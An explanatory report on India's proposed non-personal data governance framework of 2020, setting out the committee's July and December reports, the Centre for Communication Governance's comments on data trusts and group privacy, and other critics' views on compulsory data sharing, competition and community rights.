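# The Centre for Communication Governance's comments on India's non-personal data governance framework

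## What the committee proposed in July 2020

Non-personal data is data that does not identify anyone, such as weather readings or a taxi company's records with everything that could identify a passenger removed. In July 2020, a committee of experts working for the Indian government proposed a law that would require companies to share some of the non-personal data they hold with anyone who had an accepted reason to ask. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited the public to comment. The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), a research centre founded in 2013 at National Law University Delhi, was among those that responded.

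India had few models to follow. According to the law firm Trilegal's analysis, *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020), most other governments and the European Union had concentrated on the movement of non-personal data between countries. The Indian proposal dealt with the collection and use of such data within India.

### Why the ministry wanted a framework

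Indian officials had been interested in the economic value of data for some years. *Governing Non-personal Data in India* (Nachiappan, 2020) points to a consultation paper that the telecommunications regulator issued in August 2017. Soon afterwards, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, argued in its national strategy for artificial intelligence that a few technology firms held so much of the data that the rest of the sector could not access it, and called for open sharing.

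A second line of thought came from privacy law. In July 2018 a committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, delivered a draft data protection law and a report that discussed "community data", which a company gathers from many people at once. Its example was Google Maps, which works out traffic from the location and speed of many phones. The Quint's September 2019 news report, *Expert Committee to Probe ‘Economic Dimension’ of Community Data*, describes the two worries of Srikrishna's committee. Someone who shares her location may also reveal where her husband or friends are, without their consent. And a firm that finds patterns in a group's behaviour can make decisions that affect the whole group. Srikrishna's committee wanted the government to consider a law to protect such groups. In August 2019 Srikrishna added that every citizen should have access to community data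 and that the government should not have a monopoly on it.

The ministry combined two arguments in the memorandum of 13 September 2019 that set up the new committee, reproduced by SCC Online. It reasoned that community data is like a natural resource held in common, because so many people contribute to it that ownership is hard to establish. It also argued that control over various kinds of data, including e-commerce data and "AI training data", was critical for economic advantage, and that the state might need privately collected data to make policy and deliver services. The ministry asked the committee to study the issues around non-personal data and make specific suggestions on how to regulate it.

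Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, chaired the committee. Three of the other seven members were officials, from the department for industry and internal trade, the National Informatics Centre and the ministry itself. The remaining four were Debjani Ghosh, president of the technology industry association NASSCOM; Lalitesh Katragadda of Avanti Finance; Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a computer scientist at IIIT Hyderabad; and Parminder Jeet Singh of the non-profit IT for Change. In January 2020, while the committee was still at work, *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law* by Singh and Gurumurthy (2020) proposed a statute that would treat much aggregate non-personal data as a common resource. The committee's proposal six months later was similar.

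The committee published its draft on 12 July 2020, with comments due by 13 August. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, the committee wanted regulation to draw out the economic, social and public value of data through sharing, and to address the harm that its use can cause. These aims are in tension when the data was originally personal, because each new holder of an anonymised dataset is another party who might identify the people in it.

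### What counts as non-personal data

The committee defined non-personal data as any data that is not personal data under the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019. Some of it never related to a person, such as data on weather or supply chains. The rest began as personal data and was later anonymised, which means that whatever identifies people was removed.

The committee divided non-personal data into three classes. Public non-personal data is data that the government collects or generates, or that comes out of publicly funded work. It includes anonymised land records and vehicle registrations but excludes data that a law treats as confidential. Community non-personal data is raw, factual data about or from a community. The committee defined a community as any group of people who share interests and purposes and interact with one another, including purely online groups. This class includes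 the datasets of municipal corporations and electricity utilities, as well as those that telecom, e-commerce and ride-hailing companies collect from their customers. Private non-personal data comes from assets and processes that a private party owns, and includes whatever a company derives from data through its own effort, algorithms or proprietary knowledge.

These classes overlap. Trilegal pointed out that a municipal corporation's data is public under one definition and community data under another. For companies, the distinction between community and private data matters more, and the committee based it on whether the data is raw or derived. A company keeps the inferences it draws from a log of what its customers did, but the log itself belongs to the community. Nachiappan read this as telling entrepreneurs that a trustee might have more right to their data than they did.

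The committee accepted that no anonymisation technique is perfect, so people can still be harmed by re-identification (working out who they are from anonymised data). It therefore recommended standards for anonymisation and said that the person who supplied the data should have to consent both to its anonymisation and to later uses of the anonymised data. A company could ask for this consent when it first collected the data.

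The committee also proposed a category of sensitive non-personal data. It covers data that bears on national security or strategic interests, is confidential business information, might allow someone to re-identify the people in it, or could be used in ways that harm a group collectively. Non-personal data derived from sensitive personal data, such as data on health or caste, is also treated as sensitive.

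However, Trilegal found that the label brought no extra safeguards apart from some limits on transfer abroad. The firm also showed that inheritance can miss risks that arise when datasets are combined. People's addresses and travel histories are not sensitive by themselves, but together they can be used to map likely COVID-19 risk areas in a city.

### The bill beneath the definition

These proposals depended on a law that Parliament had not yet passed. The government had introduced the Personal Data Protection Bill in the lower house on 11 December 2019, and it was still before a joint parliamentary committee when PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* appeared in October 2020. Any change Parliament made to the definition of personal data would also have changed the scope of the proposed law on non-personal data.

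The bill defines personal data as data about a natural person who is directly or indirectly identifiable, including inferences drawn for profiling. It defines anonymisation as an "irreversible" process that meets standards set by a new Data Protection Authority. In *An Annotated Version of the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019*, Sinha, Hickok and colleagues (2020) at the Centre for Internet and Society objected to the word "irreversible". They cited a case in the United States in which people recovered taxi drivers' home addresses from anonymised data, and one in Australia in which people extracted individual health records from anonymised medical bills. If no technique is perfect, as the Gopalakrishnan committee held, then no anonymisation is strictly irreversible as the bill requires, and the framework depends on the Data Protection Authority choosing a workable threshold.

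Even a good threshold between personal and non-personal data would become outdated. Joshi (2020), in *Regulating Non-Personal Data*, drew on the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who argues that modern techniques can link almost any information back to an individual. Joshi argues that the boundary depends on the context, the purpose and the technology available. A dataset could therefore move from one law to the other without being altered, if someone published a second dataset that made it possible to identify people in the first.

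Clause 91 of the bill would also have let the central government, after consulting the Data Protection Authority, direct any company that handles personal data to hand over anonymised or other non-personal data. It could do so for two purposes, better targeting of services and evidence-based policymaking, and would have to disclose its directions once a year. Srikrishna's draft had no such clause, according to The Wire's *Privacy Bill Will Allow Government Access to ‘Non-Personal’ Data*. Amazon and its Indian rival Flipkart raised concerns, while Uber, which already offered bulk travel data through a service called Uber Movement, was more agreeable. Sinha and colleagues wanted the clause deleted, partly because they could not see how the government would compel organisations to share their data.

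Only the central government could use Clause 91, but the committee's plan was also open to companies, cities and universities.

### How a request for data would work

The committee defined three roles. The data principal is the person, company or community the data is about. The data custodian collects, stores and processes the data, and must do so in the principal's best interest. A data trustee exercises a community's rights, since a community cannot fill in a form or go to court by itself. The health ministry, for example, would be the trustee for citizens' health data. Trustees could also recommend to the regulator what custodians should have to disclose.

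It was unclear from the start how much practical effect the custodian's duty would have. IT for Change described the duty as enforceable in court. Interviewed for The Quint's *Non-Personal Data* (2020), Udai S. Mehta of the consumer organisation CUTS International said the text left the relation between custodian and principal unclear and urged that the duties "must not remain mere principles".

An organisation that handles data above a threshold set by the regulator would have to register as a "data business". This would apply in every industry and to government agencies. Data businesses would have to give open access to their metadata, meaning descriptions of the data they hold, so that others could find out what data to ask for. In the committee's example, car makers collect road data through sensors, and a start-up that sees the metadata could combine the road data with traffic data to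 find the safest routes.

Anyone may then send the custodian a request on one of three grounds. A sovereign purpose covers national security and legal requirements. A public interest purpose covers policy making and better services. An economic purpose covers requests that would make competition between firms fairer or that include an offer of payment.

The price would depend on the type of data and hardly at all on who requests it. According to PRS Legislative Research, public data, community data and the raw or factual part of private data would be free, while private data to which the holder has added significant value through processing would carry a fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory fee. Algorithms and proprietary knowledge would be exempt from sharing.

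If the custodian refused, the request would go to a new regulator, the Non-Personal Data Authority, which would weigh the social, public or economic benefit of sharing. The committee wanted experts in data governance and technology to staff the authority, which would also write guidelines on sharing and on risk. It would therefore have considerable discretion, including over how much processing counts as "significant".

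### The economic case for compulsory sharing

According to Trilegal, the committee argued that a few companies had captured the value of data and become monopolies in the absence of regulation, and that citizens and communities were missing out on potential benefits. It hoped wider data sharing would "spur innovation at an unprecedented scale", and expected Indian start-ups in particular to gain.

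IT for Change, Singh's organisation, put the case most fully in two newspaper articles. Its *Treating Data as Commons* compares data to roads and electricity, which states owned or regulated closely so that every business could use them and nobody wasted money building them twice. Digital companies, by contrast, own every layer of a service, including the data. The article attributes their size to this and reports that seven of the world's ten largest companies had a data-centric model. Start-ups copy the method and try to build private stores of data. If data were available to all, firms would have to compete on what they did with it.

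The second article, IT for Change's *Data is an Economic Resource*, extends the argument to AI and calls non-personal data its "the real fuel". The AI strategies of Britain, France and the European Union all relied on widespread data sharing, but the companies whose monopoly they were meant to counter had no reason to share voluntarily. In practice, whoever collects data owns its value, and a company that anonymises its data also escapes privacy law. The law must therefore assign economic rights in data, and the committee assigned them to the community. Otherwise, on this view, India would depend on American or Chinese AI.

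This reasoning is most persuasive for a dataset that has no substitute, such as a city's traffic history, and weaker where a start-up could buy or gather comparable data. It also assumes that companies will keep collecting as much data once competitors can get the raw records for free. Nachiappan thought that compulsory sharing might lead technology firms to cut back their investments and operations in India.

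### An invented example

Suppose a ride-hailing company holds two years of trip records from one Indian city. The records show each trip's starting point, destination, time and fare, but the company has removed names, telephone numbers and account details. The company is large enough to be a registered data business, and its metadata is open. The city wants the records to redraw its bus routes, and a start-up wants them to run shared minibuses in competition with the company. Under the committee's rules, their requests would be handled roughly as follows.

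| Who asks, and for what | Ground | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The city, for the trip records | Public interest | Free |
| The start-up, for the same records | Economic | Free |
| The start-up, for the company's hourly estimates of demand in each district | Economic | A fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory fee, if the processing added significant value |
| The start-up, for the algorithm that sets fares | None available | Exempt from sharing |

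The company would decide first on each request. If it refused the city, the Non-Personal Data Authority would weigh the public benefit of better bus routes. If it refused the start-up, the Authority would weigh the economic benefit of a new competitor. The city could not use clause 91 instead, because only the central government could.

The company's best defence would probably be privacy. Trip records can show where a passenger lives and where she goes at night, and the American taxi case suggests that removing names may not be enough to protect her. The company could argue that its records are sensitive non-personal data, although the committee did not make sensitivity a general bar to sharing. It might also ask who would represent the passengers. The health ministry was an obvious trustee for health data, but if the trustee here were the city's own transport department, the same government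 would be requesting the records and representing the people in them.

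## What CCG told the ministry

CCG researches information law and regularly comments on government proposals. According to National Law University Delhi's *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi*, CCG's funders have included private foundations and the ministry itself, and India's telecommunications regulator used wording from a CCG submission in its rules on differential pricing.

The university lists ten CCG submissions from 2020. Six deal with Indian policy on data or AI, including the one on non-personal data, which was almost certainly a response to the July report. MyGov's *Share Your Inputs on Draft Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020), the government's page for collecting responses, gives a deadline of 13 September, a month later than the original. The web address where CCG first posted its comments contains "2020/09", and MyGov did not open the consultation on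 the revised report until 28 December.

The government received 1,456 responses in the first round and promised to keep them confidential. CCG published its own comments, which it cites without naming individual authors, but neither of the two links it has given for them worked in late 2026. The best available evidence of what CCG told the ministry is *Response to Call for Inputs*, which it sent to the UN human rights office for a report on privacy. Jhalak Kakkar, CCG's executive director, and her colleague Nidhi Singh wrote it after October 2020, while the Personal Data Protection Bill was still before Parliament.

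They recall that CCG found both "appreciable suggestions" and "concerning proposals" in the July report, but do not say which of the committee's ideas fell into each group. They cite the comments for only a few points, mostly about data trusts, and do not report what CCG recommended on the definition of non-personal data, compulsory sharing or competition.

### Data trusts

In the research that Kakkar and Singh draw on, a data trust is an intermediary that represents many users in dealing with the companies that process their data. It has a fiduciary duty to act in its members' best interests. They compare it to a mutual fund manager, because users who cannot judge a service's privacy risks rely on the trust to do so, much as investors rely on the manager to choose shares. The members set conditions in advance, such as a ban on passing their data to third parties. Because the trust acts for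 many people, it can also bargain with a company in a way that a single user cannot.

The committee used the term "data trust" differently. In an August 2020 post, Joshi interpreted the July report's data trust as a pool of data from various sources, managed by public authorities. The manager of such a pool mainly has to make data available, while the trust Kakkar and Singh describe has to decide whether its members would want their data made available.

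CCG told the committee that the July report seemed to present data trusts as institutions for sharing data. It doubted how far the trusts would act as managers or stewards on behalf of the people concerned, and it wanted more detail on their structure and functioning.

Joshi's reading and the ride-hailing example both support the objection. A trust that represented passengers could let the city use their trip records to plan bus routes on condition that nobody published individual journeys, whereas the manager of a pool would have no members to consult. The committee's example of a data trustee was a government ministry. Even if the committee had replied that the trustee would represent passengers, they would depend on one part of the government to restrain another if public authorities also managed the pool.

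CCG recommended testing data trusts thoroughly before introducing them widely. This was reasonable because data trusts had such a short record, but a trial might not have given the committee all the information it needed. Companies that volunteer for a trial are willing to share data. Their participation would show whether the contracts and software work, but not much about how a trust deals with companies that refuse, which are the ones the committee's plan was designed for.

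Kakkar and Singh add a legal difficulty, without citing the 2020 comments. They say Indian law does not envisage data as something a trust can hold, so Parliament might have to change it. They point to section 8 of the Indian Trusts Act of 1882, which deals with the subject matter of a trust. This would have been a smaller obstacle for the committee than for a private group setting up a trust under existing law, because the committee was already asking for a new statute, which could have created the new kind of trust and defined its duties.

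They also cite CCG's comments for the general principle that any framework should centre on Indians' privacy and data protection rights against both private and public bodies. Including public bodies matters because the committee proposed to address the power of large technology companies partly by giving the state more access to their data. If a company hands a passenger's trip records to a government department, the passenger faces a new privacy risk from the department, and still faces the old one if the company keeps its copy.

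The principle is less helpful for data that was never about people. Kakkar and Singh describe non-personal data as "anonymised and deidentified personal data", which leaves out the weather readings and supply-chain records that the committee also wanted to cover. A commitment to privacy does little to settle whether a manufacturer should have to share its machine readings, because that depends on commercial fairness and the incentive to collect data.

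### Putting group privacy into practice

In *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy*, CCG researchers Sukriti and Srivastava (March 2026) wrote that the committee's July report wanted the Non-Personal Data Authority to take account of group privacy but did not explain how. They linked to CCG's 2020 comments in the same passage, which is weak evidence that CCG made the same criticism to the ministry.

Group privacy protects a group from harm done through data about it, even when no member can be identified. Sukriti and Srivastava cite research on a predictive policing system in Delhi. The police mapped the frequency of emergency calls and crime, but the data reflected the bias of earlier policing. The resulting "hotspots" reinforced themselves, and the police watched marginalised communities more closely, even though the system didn't need personal data about anyone.

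Better anonymisation would not have protected the people in those neighbourhoods. To protect them, a regulator would have to recognise them as a group, decide who could speak for them, and weigh the harm to them against whatever the police gained. The committee had told the Authority to weigh the benefits of sharing data, but had not said how much harm to a group should outweigh those benefits.

Two essays in *Emerging Trends in Data Governance* (2022), which the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) edited, address parts of this problem. The essays give their writers' own arguments, which CCG did not present as its position.

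Arindrajit Basu and Amber Sinha ask when a right over data should belong to a group instead of its individual members. According to the editors' summary, they think the rights should stay with individuals and groups can be useful intermediaries for enforcing them. If a group's rights conflict with an individual's, they think the individual's should prevail. The committee, by contrast, had started with rights that belonged to the community.

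Basu and Sinha's rule protects minorities within a group. If most passengers were happy for the city to have their trip records but a few who travel to a psychiatric clinic were not, neither the majority nor a trustee acting for it could overrule them.

However, the rule is hard to apply to anonymised data. To leave out one passenger's trips, the company has to know which trips are hers, and if it can still tell, it has not fully anonymised the records. She would have to object before anonymisation, when she is unlikely to know who will later ask for the data or why. The rule would also do little for the neighbourhoods in Delhi, where the harm did not depend on any one person's data.

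Basu and Sinha also consider groups that exist only because an algorithm created them. A ride-hailing company's software might, for instance, pick out passengers who will accept a higher fare late at night. These passengers do not know they form a group, so they cannot organise or ask a trustee to represent them. Basu and Sinha see algorithmic transparency as the first step towards working out how such a group could exercise rights.

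That would have required an addition to the committee's plan, which exempted algorithms from sharing. In principle, the exemption could have stayed, because a company could tell the regulator or the passengers how its software groups people without giving the software to a competitor. But the committee's metadata rules would not have ensured this by themselves, because a description of the data a company holds need not include the categories it sorts its customers into.

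Kritika Bhardwaj and Siddharth Peter de Souza are closer to the committee on the principle of community rights. According to the editors, they believe every regulatory framework for data must include the rights of groups or communities. They would classify communities by identity and interests, and they want the law to consider social, cultural and political concerns as well as commercial value. A community might form around a need, a type of work or a social cause. Its members should be able to find out what data others use, where and how they use it, and how that use affects them.

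Compared with this classification, the committee's definition of a community had a gap because it required members to interact with one another. Drivers who organise for better pay would easily qualify, but people of the same caste who live in different parts of a city and have never met might not, even though a lender or employer could use data to treat them all alike.

Bhardwaj and de Souza also warn against "needless formalisation". Communities differ in how they form and operate, and they can disappear, so a law that recognises only registered bodies with fixed membership could prevent some of them from organising.

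This warning is hard to reconcile with a system in which communities can demand data. A company that receives a request from a trustee needs to know that the trustee represents the community. Without a formal check, a competitor could set up a front organisation and use it to obtain records for free. One compromise would be to ask for little proof from groups that object to a release and more from groups that want the data, because a mistaken objection delays the release but nobody can reliably recall data once it is out. The Authority would still have to decide what to do when two groups claimed to speak for the same people.

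### CCG's views on data for AI

The committee was particularly interested in AI. Kakkar and Singh quote its statement that "abundant availability of data is a primary driver for AI". Their discussion of AI draws on two other CCG submissions from 2020, one to NITI Aayog on responsible AI and one on a telecommunications department paper about an "Indian Artificial Intelligence Stack". The views below therefore cannot be attributed to the comments on non-personal data, but they concern many of the same issues.

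Kakkar and Singh doubt that anonymisation gives people enough protection when their data is used to train AI. Organisations often anonymise a dataset and release only a sample of it for this purpose, but AI systems can re-identify the people in it. They cite a 2019 paper by Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye on re-identification in incomplete datasets. A company that releases a sample can argue that an apparent match might be a different person with similar characteristics, but this argument is much weaker if an attacker can estimate how likely the match is to be correct.

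The Personal Data Protection Bill left a gap because it did not generally regulate anonymised personal data, which AI systems rely on heavily. Under the bill, the Data Protection Authority was to set anonymisation standards. Those standards could make companies prepare data more carefully before sharing it, but they would not by themselves control what a recipient did with it afterwards.

Kakkar and Singh also argue that analysis of very large datasets may make traditional consent meaningless, because users know little or nothing about how the algorithms behave, what the data is for or what conclusions the analysis will produce. The same objection applies to the committee's proposal that people consent to the anonymisation and later use of their data. If a ride-hailing company asked for this consent when a passenger opened an account, neither could know which start-up would request the records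 two years later. A more specific request at that point would give passengers more information, but the company would need to keep a way of contacting them.

Kakkar and Singh come closest to discussing compulsory sharing between companies in a passage on a draft e-commerce policy. Under the draft, local start-ups that met certain criteria would receive data stored in India. They found it unclear how this would fit with consent or with purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation should use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected it. The committee could answer that its own plan covered only non-personal data, to which these requirements did not apply, but the strength of that answer depends on how well personal data is anonymised.

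CCG recommends a higher regulatory threshold for government use than for use by private companies, because the state can use AI to distribute benefits, conduct surveillance and enforce the law. A framework that followed this advice would need to examine how an agency planned to use a dataset, as well as whether its request fell under one of the committee's accepted grounds.

Some of their reasoning still favours wider access to Indian data. India is likely to import AI systems from the United States, the European Union and China, and NITI Aayog also hoped that India would become an "AI Garage" supplying other emerging economies. In both cases, people would use systems outside the setting in which developers built them. Kakkar and Singh warn that this creates risks to safety, privacy, accuracy and reliability, and want developers to train systems on data relevant to the place of use. An Indian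 start-up with no data from Indian customers would struggle to do that.

But more data is not necessarily more representative. Kakkar and Singh welcomed NITI Aayog's proposal to identify and reduce biases in datasets, but argued that datasets are biased because they come from an unequal society, in which caste, gender and income affect how people live and whether anyone records it. Marginalised communities have often been underrepresented in data collection. A ride-hailing company's records, for example, contain nothing about people who cannot afford its fares. If a city used only those records to redraw its bus routes, it could improve service for people who already have another way to travel.

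## Other responses and the revised report of December 2020

The committee counted more than 1,500 responses to the July report, slightly more than the government reported. It completed a revised version, the December report, on 16 December 2020, and the ministry accepted comments on it until 31 January 2021.

Some critics of the July plan feared that compulsory sharing would discourage investment, while others thought it would barely affect the dominant firms. The committee responded mainly by narrowing the plan. Paragraph 2.3 of the revised report lists the changes but does not link any of them to a particular respondent, so the list is not evidence that CCG's comments had an effect.

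### What the committee changed

The revised plan centres on high-value datasets, which benefit the public and are created and maintained by a data trustee. The trustee requests the data from companies and government bodies, then gives access to organisations that apply for it. In July, the committee had wanted applicants to ask companies directly. Paragraph 8.5 excludes such requests from the revised plan.

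| Subject | July report | December report | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Bill | Clause 91 also covers non-personal data | Parliament should take non-personal data out of the bill | 5.1–5.3 |
| Anonymisation | The person must consent | The company gives notice and the person may opt out | 5.4 |
| Metadata | Open access | Organisations registered in India may query a directory but not download it | 6.3–6.4 |
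| Data trustee | The "most appropriate representative body" | A government body or a non-profit, with one trustee for each dataset | 7.7 |
| Private companies' data | Raw data free, processed data for a fee | Selected raw fields and aggregates, but no inferences | 8.10 |
| Requests between businesses | Allowed on economic grounds | No recommendation | 8.3 |

To separate the two laws, the committee wanted Parliament to delete clauses 91(2) and 93(x) from the bill. Where personal and non-personal data are inextricably linked, the bill would govern the whole dataset. It would also govern anonymised data again as soon as anyone re-identified the people in it.

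The committee again acknowledged that people could be re-identified from anonymised data and concluded that they needed more protection. But it then replaced consent with an opt-out, which protects them less because a person who does nothing is treated as having agreed. Opting out also has no effect on data that a company has already anonymised.

For metadata, companies would disclose only the names of the fields they collect, so a hospital would disclose that it records age, weight and symptoms, for instance. Mishra and Agarwal (2026), in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, still thought that disclosing metadata could harm companies' commercial interests and people's privacy. If only field names are disclosed, the commercial risk seems more serious, since a competitor could learn what a company considers worth measuring.

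A private company would have to supply selected fields of its raw data, as well as aggregates such as averages. It could keep whatever it had inferred by combining data or applying its own algorithms. It could charge for anonymising and sharing the data but not for collecting it. Cloud providers and other firms that process data for clients would not have to share their clients' data (paragraph 7.5).

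The Esya Centre's *Response Second Draft Report on NPD Governance Framework* listed the removal of business-to-business sharing among the major changes. That is correct for direct requests, but a start-up could still get a competitor's records through a trustee. Paragraph 7.6 lists helping new businesses as one of the purposes of a high-value dataset.

### The ride-hailing example under the new rules

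The committee itself used a similar example in paragraph 8.11, in which a non-profit trustee asks all the major ride-hailing platforms for the start time, end time and location of rides so it can study a city's traffic.

In the invented case, the city and the minibus start-up would now apply to a trustee of this kind. The trustee would have to ask the company's large competitors for their records too. It could ask only for the fields it needed, which would probably not include fares. The records would no longer be entirely free, because the company could charge the trustee for processing and the trustee could charge applicants a nominal fee.

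Under the new distinction between aggregate and inferred data, the trustee could have the company's hourly estimates of demand if they were simple counts of past trips in each district, since those would be aggregate data. Forecasts from the company's own model would be inferred data, which the company could refuse to share even if the start-up offered to pay.

The company would also have a better privacy defence than under the July report, because paragraph 8.6 excludes sharing that is likely to violate the privacy of individuals, groups or communities. If the company refused the trustee on this ground, the Non-Personal Data Authority would decide. But the Authority would have no role if the trustee turned down the start-up, because paragraph 7.10 limits its role to refusals by custodians.

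### Compulsory sharing and competition

In *Economic Governance of Data* (2021), Parminder Jeet Singh, who sat on the committee, and Anita Gurumurthy make a fuller case for mandatory data sharing than the committee did. They argue that most of data's economic value lies in patterns across many people. One person's records add almost nothing to the pooled data, so she cannot bargain over them and has little reason to withhold them, yet a company that learns from the pool can exploit everyone like her. They conclude that individual rights cannot solve this problem and that communities need a collective right to the data.

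Singh and Gurumurthy cite Europe as evidence that milder measures fail. They say the EU law that lets people move their personal data to another service did not help European companies challenge the American giants and may have strengthened the giants. They expect the EU's plan for trustworthy data intermediaries to disappoint as well, because people are too attached to the large platforms to go through anyone else.

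In *Regulations Proposed by Draft Report on Non-Personal Data Need a Relook*, Burman (2020), then at the think tank Carnegie India, objected that the committee had not explained why competition law and the Competition Commission of India were inadequate. Burman also saw no evidence that compulsory sharing would increase innovation, and compared such sharing to the expropriation of private property. The comparison is imperfect because a company that shares data can keep using it, though it loses exclusive use, which may be the reason it paid to collect the data.

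The committee answered Burman's question briefly in December. In paragraph 9.6 it noted that the Competition Act deals with the anti-competitive effects of data and creates no rights in it. In paragraph 7.12 it added that its Authority, unlike the Competition Commission, would actively support Indian start-ups. These differences explain why competition law could not serve the same purpose as the committee's framework, but not why every industry needed the framework. An opinion article in BloombergQuint, *Mandatory Sharing Of Non-Personal Data At Odds With Competition Law*, had warned that an untested mandate could create conflicting standards. The committee replied to such concerns that the regulators' roles should be "harmonised", but did not say how.

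Burman had also predicted that firms would stay small to avoid the duties that come with handling more data, as Indian manufacturers had done under size-based rules. The committee reduced the burden by making registration a one-time disclosure instead of a licence, but it kept the threshold.

Researchers at the Centre for Internet and Society criticised the plan in both rounds. In the first, Rathi, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Inputs to the Report on the Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, warned that much of the data it covered concerned companies' own assets and products, and that such data is among the least likely to keep competitors out. Sharing it could take away small firms' one advantage and help richer firms. They recommended a separate analysis for each sector. In the second round, Nair, Bedi and Sinha (2021), in *Comments on the Report on the Non-Personal Data Governance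 Framework*, argued that sharing would do too little about companies such as Facebook, Amazon and Google, whose services become more useful as more people join them. They wanted the government to regulate such firms like public utilities rather than break them up.

These criticisms are compatible, because a small firm could lose its only advantage while Amazon kept most of its own. Aniruddh Nigam of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a legal think tank, generally sympathised with the committee but made the same point about Amazon. Nigam wrote in *The long road ahead in making community data rights real* that a new online shop with Amazon's sales data would still lack Amazon's logistics and customers. Nigam wanted rules that let users move their data and let rival services work together, along with changes to competition law.

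Much the same applies to ride-hailing. Two years of trip records might help the start-up choose its first routes, but it would still need enough drivers near the passengers who open its app. The December report made sharing less burdensome for the company, which partly addresses the fears about investment. But it did this partly by giving competitors less, and it added no measures to address the network effects that worried Nair and colleagues.

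The revised report did not supply the missing evidence either. In *Comments on the ‘Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data’*, Bailey, Parsheera and Sane (2021) had urged the ministry to study the problems and consequences more deeply before intervening on such a scale, and to revisit India's existing open data policies. The revised report's economic analysis, in paragraph 9.9, uses the economist Ronald Coase's ideas about transaction costs and side effects on third parties, but does not estimate the costs or benefits of sharing data.

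### Whether sharing would speed up innovation

Srijoni Sen, Inder Gopal and D. Manjunath were more optimistic. Their paper, *Non-Personal Data: Policy, Economics and Technology* (2021), followed a series of panel discussions hosted by the Indian Institute of Science, IIT Bombay and the National Law School in Bangalore. They argue that compulsory sharing need not reduce innovation, because ride-hailing and social media companies collect data to run their main business and would still need it if others could also use it.

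They add that outsiders often find the new uses, and that these uses tend to need data from several sources. In Pune, a start-up combined information on street lights, crowds, buildings and crime to find the safest walking routes. None of the holders of that data would likely have built the service alone.

Their examples are better evidence for sharing in general than for the committee's plan. They say an app that shows whether an approaching bus has free seats raised ridership by about 5% in cities such as Surat, but the app uses data from public transport. The tractor maker John Deere built a successful data service for farmers from information its own machines collected. Neither case shows how a private company would behave once it had to supply records its competitors could use. Many of the large data companies that could have told them this refused to take part, even anonymously.

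Sen and colleagues also thought that a company should recover some of the cost of collecting data, because otherwise it would collect less. This seems to conflict with their view that companies collect the data for their own purposes anyway, but both claims can be true of different datasets. A ride-hailing company cannot operate without recording trips, but it might stop paying for extra road sensors if it had to share the readings. The committee's ban on charging for collection covers both kinds of data.

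Access to data alone might not be enough for AI. Nigam pointed out that developers also need standardised, high-quality data, skilled people and a financial reason to build products for local needs. Nair and colleagues identified copyright as another obstacle. The committee had argued in paragraph 9.3 that extracting selected fields would not infringe the copyright in a database, but its examples of non-personal data included photographs and videos, which can themselves be copyrighted. Nair and colleagues suggested that the committee support wider copyright exceptions, including for commercial uses, because many AI techniques have to copy data to learn from it.

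### Community rights and who exercises them

The strongest defence of community rights came from Nigam's *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data*, which called the term "essentially hollow" as the committee used it but valued it as a demand for distributive justice. Buyers and sellers in India generate Amazon's sales data, yet they have no say in its use and Indian businesses cannot obtain it. Nigam thought the idea could be given a firmer basis, for example in the public trust doctrine, under which the state holds certain resources for the public's benefit.

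Nigam also cited the work of Elinor Ostrom and Sheila Foster on commons, which shows that communities can govern shared resources fairly and efficiently. But a community first has to know who its members are. Nigam gave the example of a city's public transport data, where the community could be all residents, only public transport users, or each neighbourhood separately. Few residents are likely to attend meetings about such data, so Nigam wanted local trials of different arrangements before the government settled on one.

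Critics focused on the trustee. Rathi and colleagues noted that the July report gave no method for choosing one and assumed that everyone in a community had the same interests. They recommended that communities appoint their trustees through representative procedures, and that any individual be able to complain about a trustee. They also saw a conflict of interest in letting a government body that wanted data appoint itself trustee.

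The committee answered part of this. Under paragraph 7.8, the Authority would check that a trustee could manage the data and that a minimum number of community organisations had expressed interest, and there would be a public consultation about the dataset. Nair and colleagues welcomed the greater clarity. Trustees would also have to set up a complaints procedure. Besides ministries, the committee's examples of trustees now included a residents' group looking after data on waste in Whitefield, Bangalore.

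An expression of interest from a few organisations does not amount to a mandate from the community. Access Now (2021), an international digital rights organisation, said it remained unclear how trustees would show that they legitimately represented anyone. Because each dataset has only one trustee, a minority that distrusted that trustee could not choose another. Mishra and Agarwal add that powerful companies could set up their own non-profit trustees, which a regulator might struggle to detect.

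To justify community rights, the committee looked at rules for natural resources, traditional knowledge and genetic resources, and found five common principles (paragraph 9.8). One of these, that the community should consent to the use of its resource, would be a stronger safeguard. The committee gave examples of how it had applied the other four principles, but none for consent.

The definition of a community stayed almost the same, and Nair and colleagues complained that it still ignored inequality and competing interests within groups. They also noted that the committee had not defined "harm" or "public good", so trustees had to use data only in the community's interest without a clear test of what that interest was. CCG's doubt about whether data trusts would act on people's behalf also applied to these trustees. The December report gave them a duty of care, but their main task was still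 to build and share datasets.

### Whether personal data should come first

Access Now thought the whole framework was "premature". It wanted Parliament to pass the personal data law first and the new Data Protection Authority to start enforcing it, after which the authority could study the committee's recommendations. It argued that creating a second regulator at the same time would divide scarce money and attention, and that the two regulators would argue over data that was not clearly personal or non-personal.

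There is a reasonable case against waiting. Singh and Gurumurthy argue that a lack of economic rules for data favours the few companies that already hold most of it, and that the United States was promoting trade rules that would prevent countries from regulating data later. The committee also thought the two regulators would have different roles, one preventing harm to individuals and the other helping to realise the value of data. Weather readings and data from industrial machines raise few privacy questions, so a law limited to them could have gone ahead on its own.

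The committee's plan was not limited to them. The plan still depended on the unpassed bill, and the committee now wanted Parliament to add the opt-out to that bill. Access Now was right about the order for data that had once been personal.

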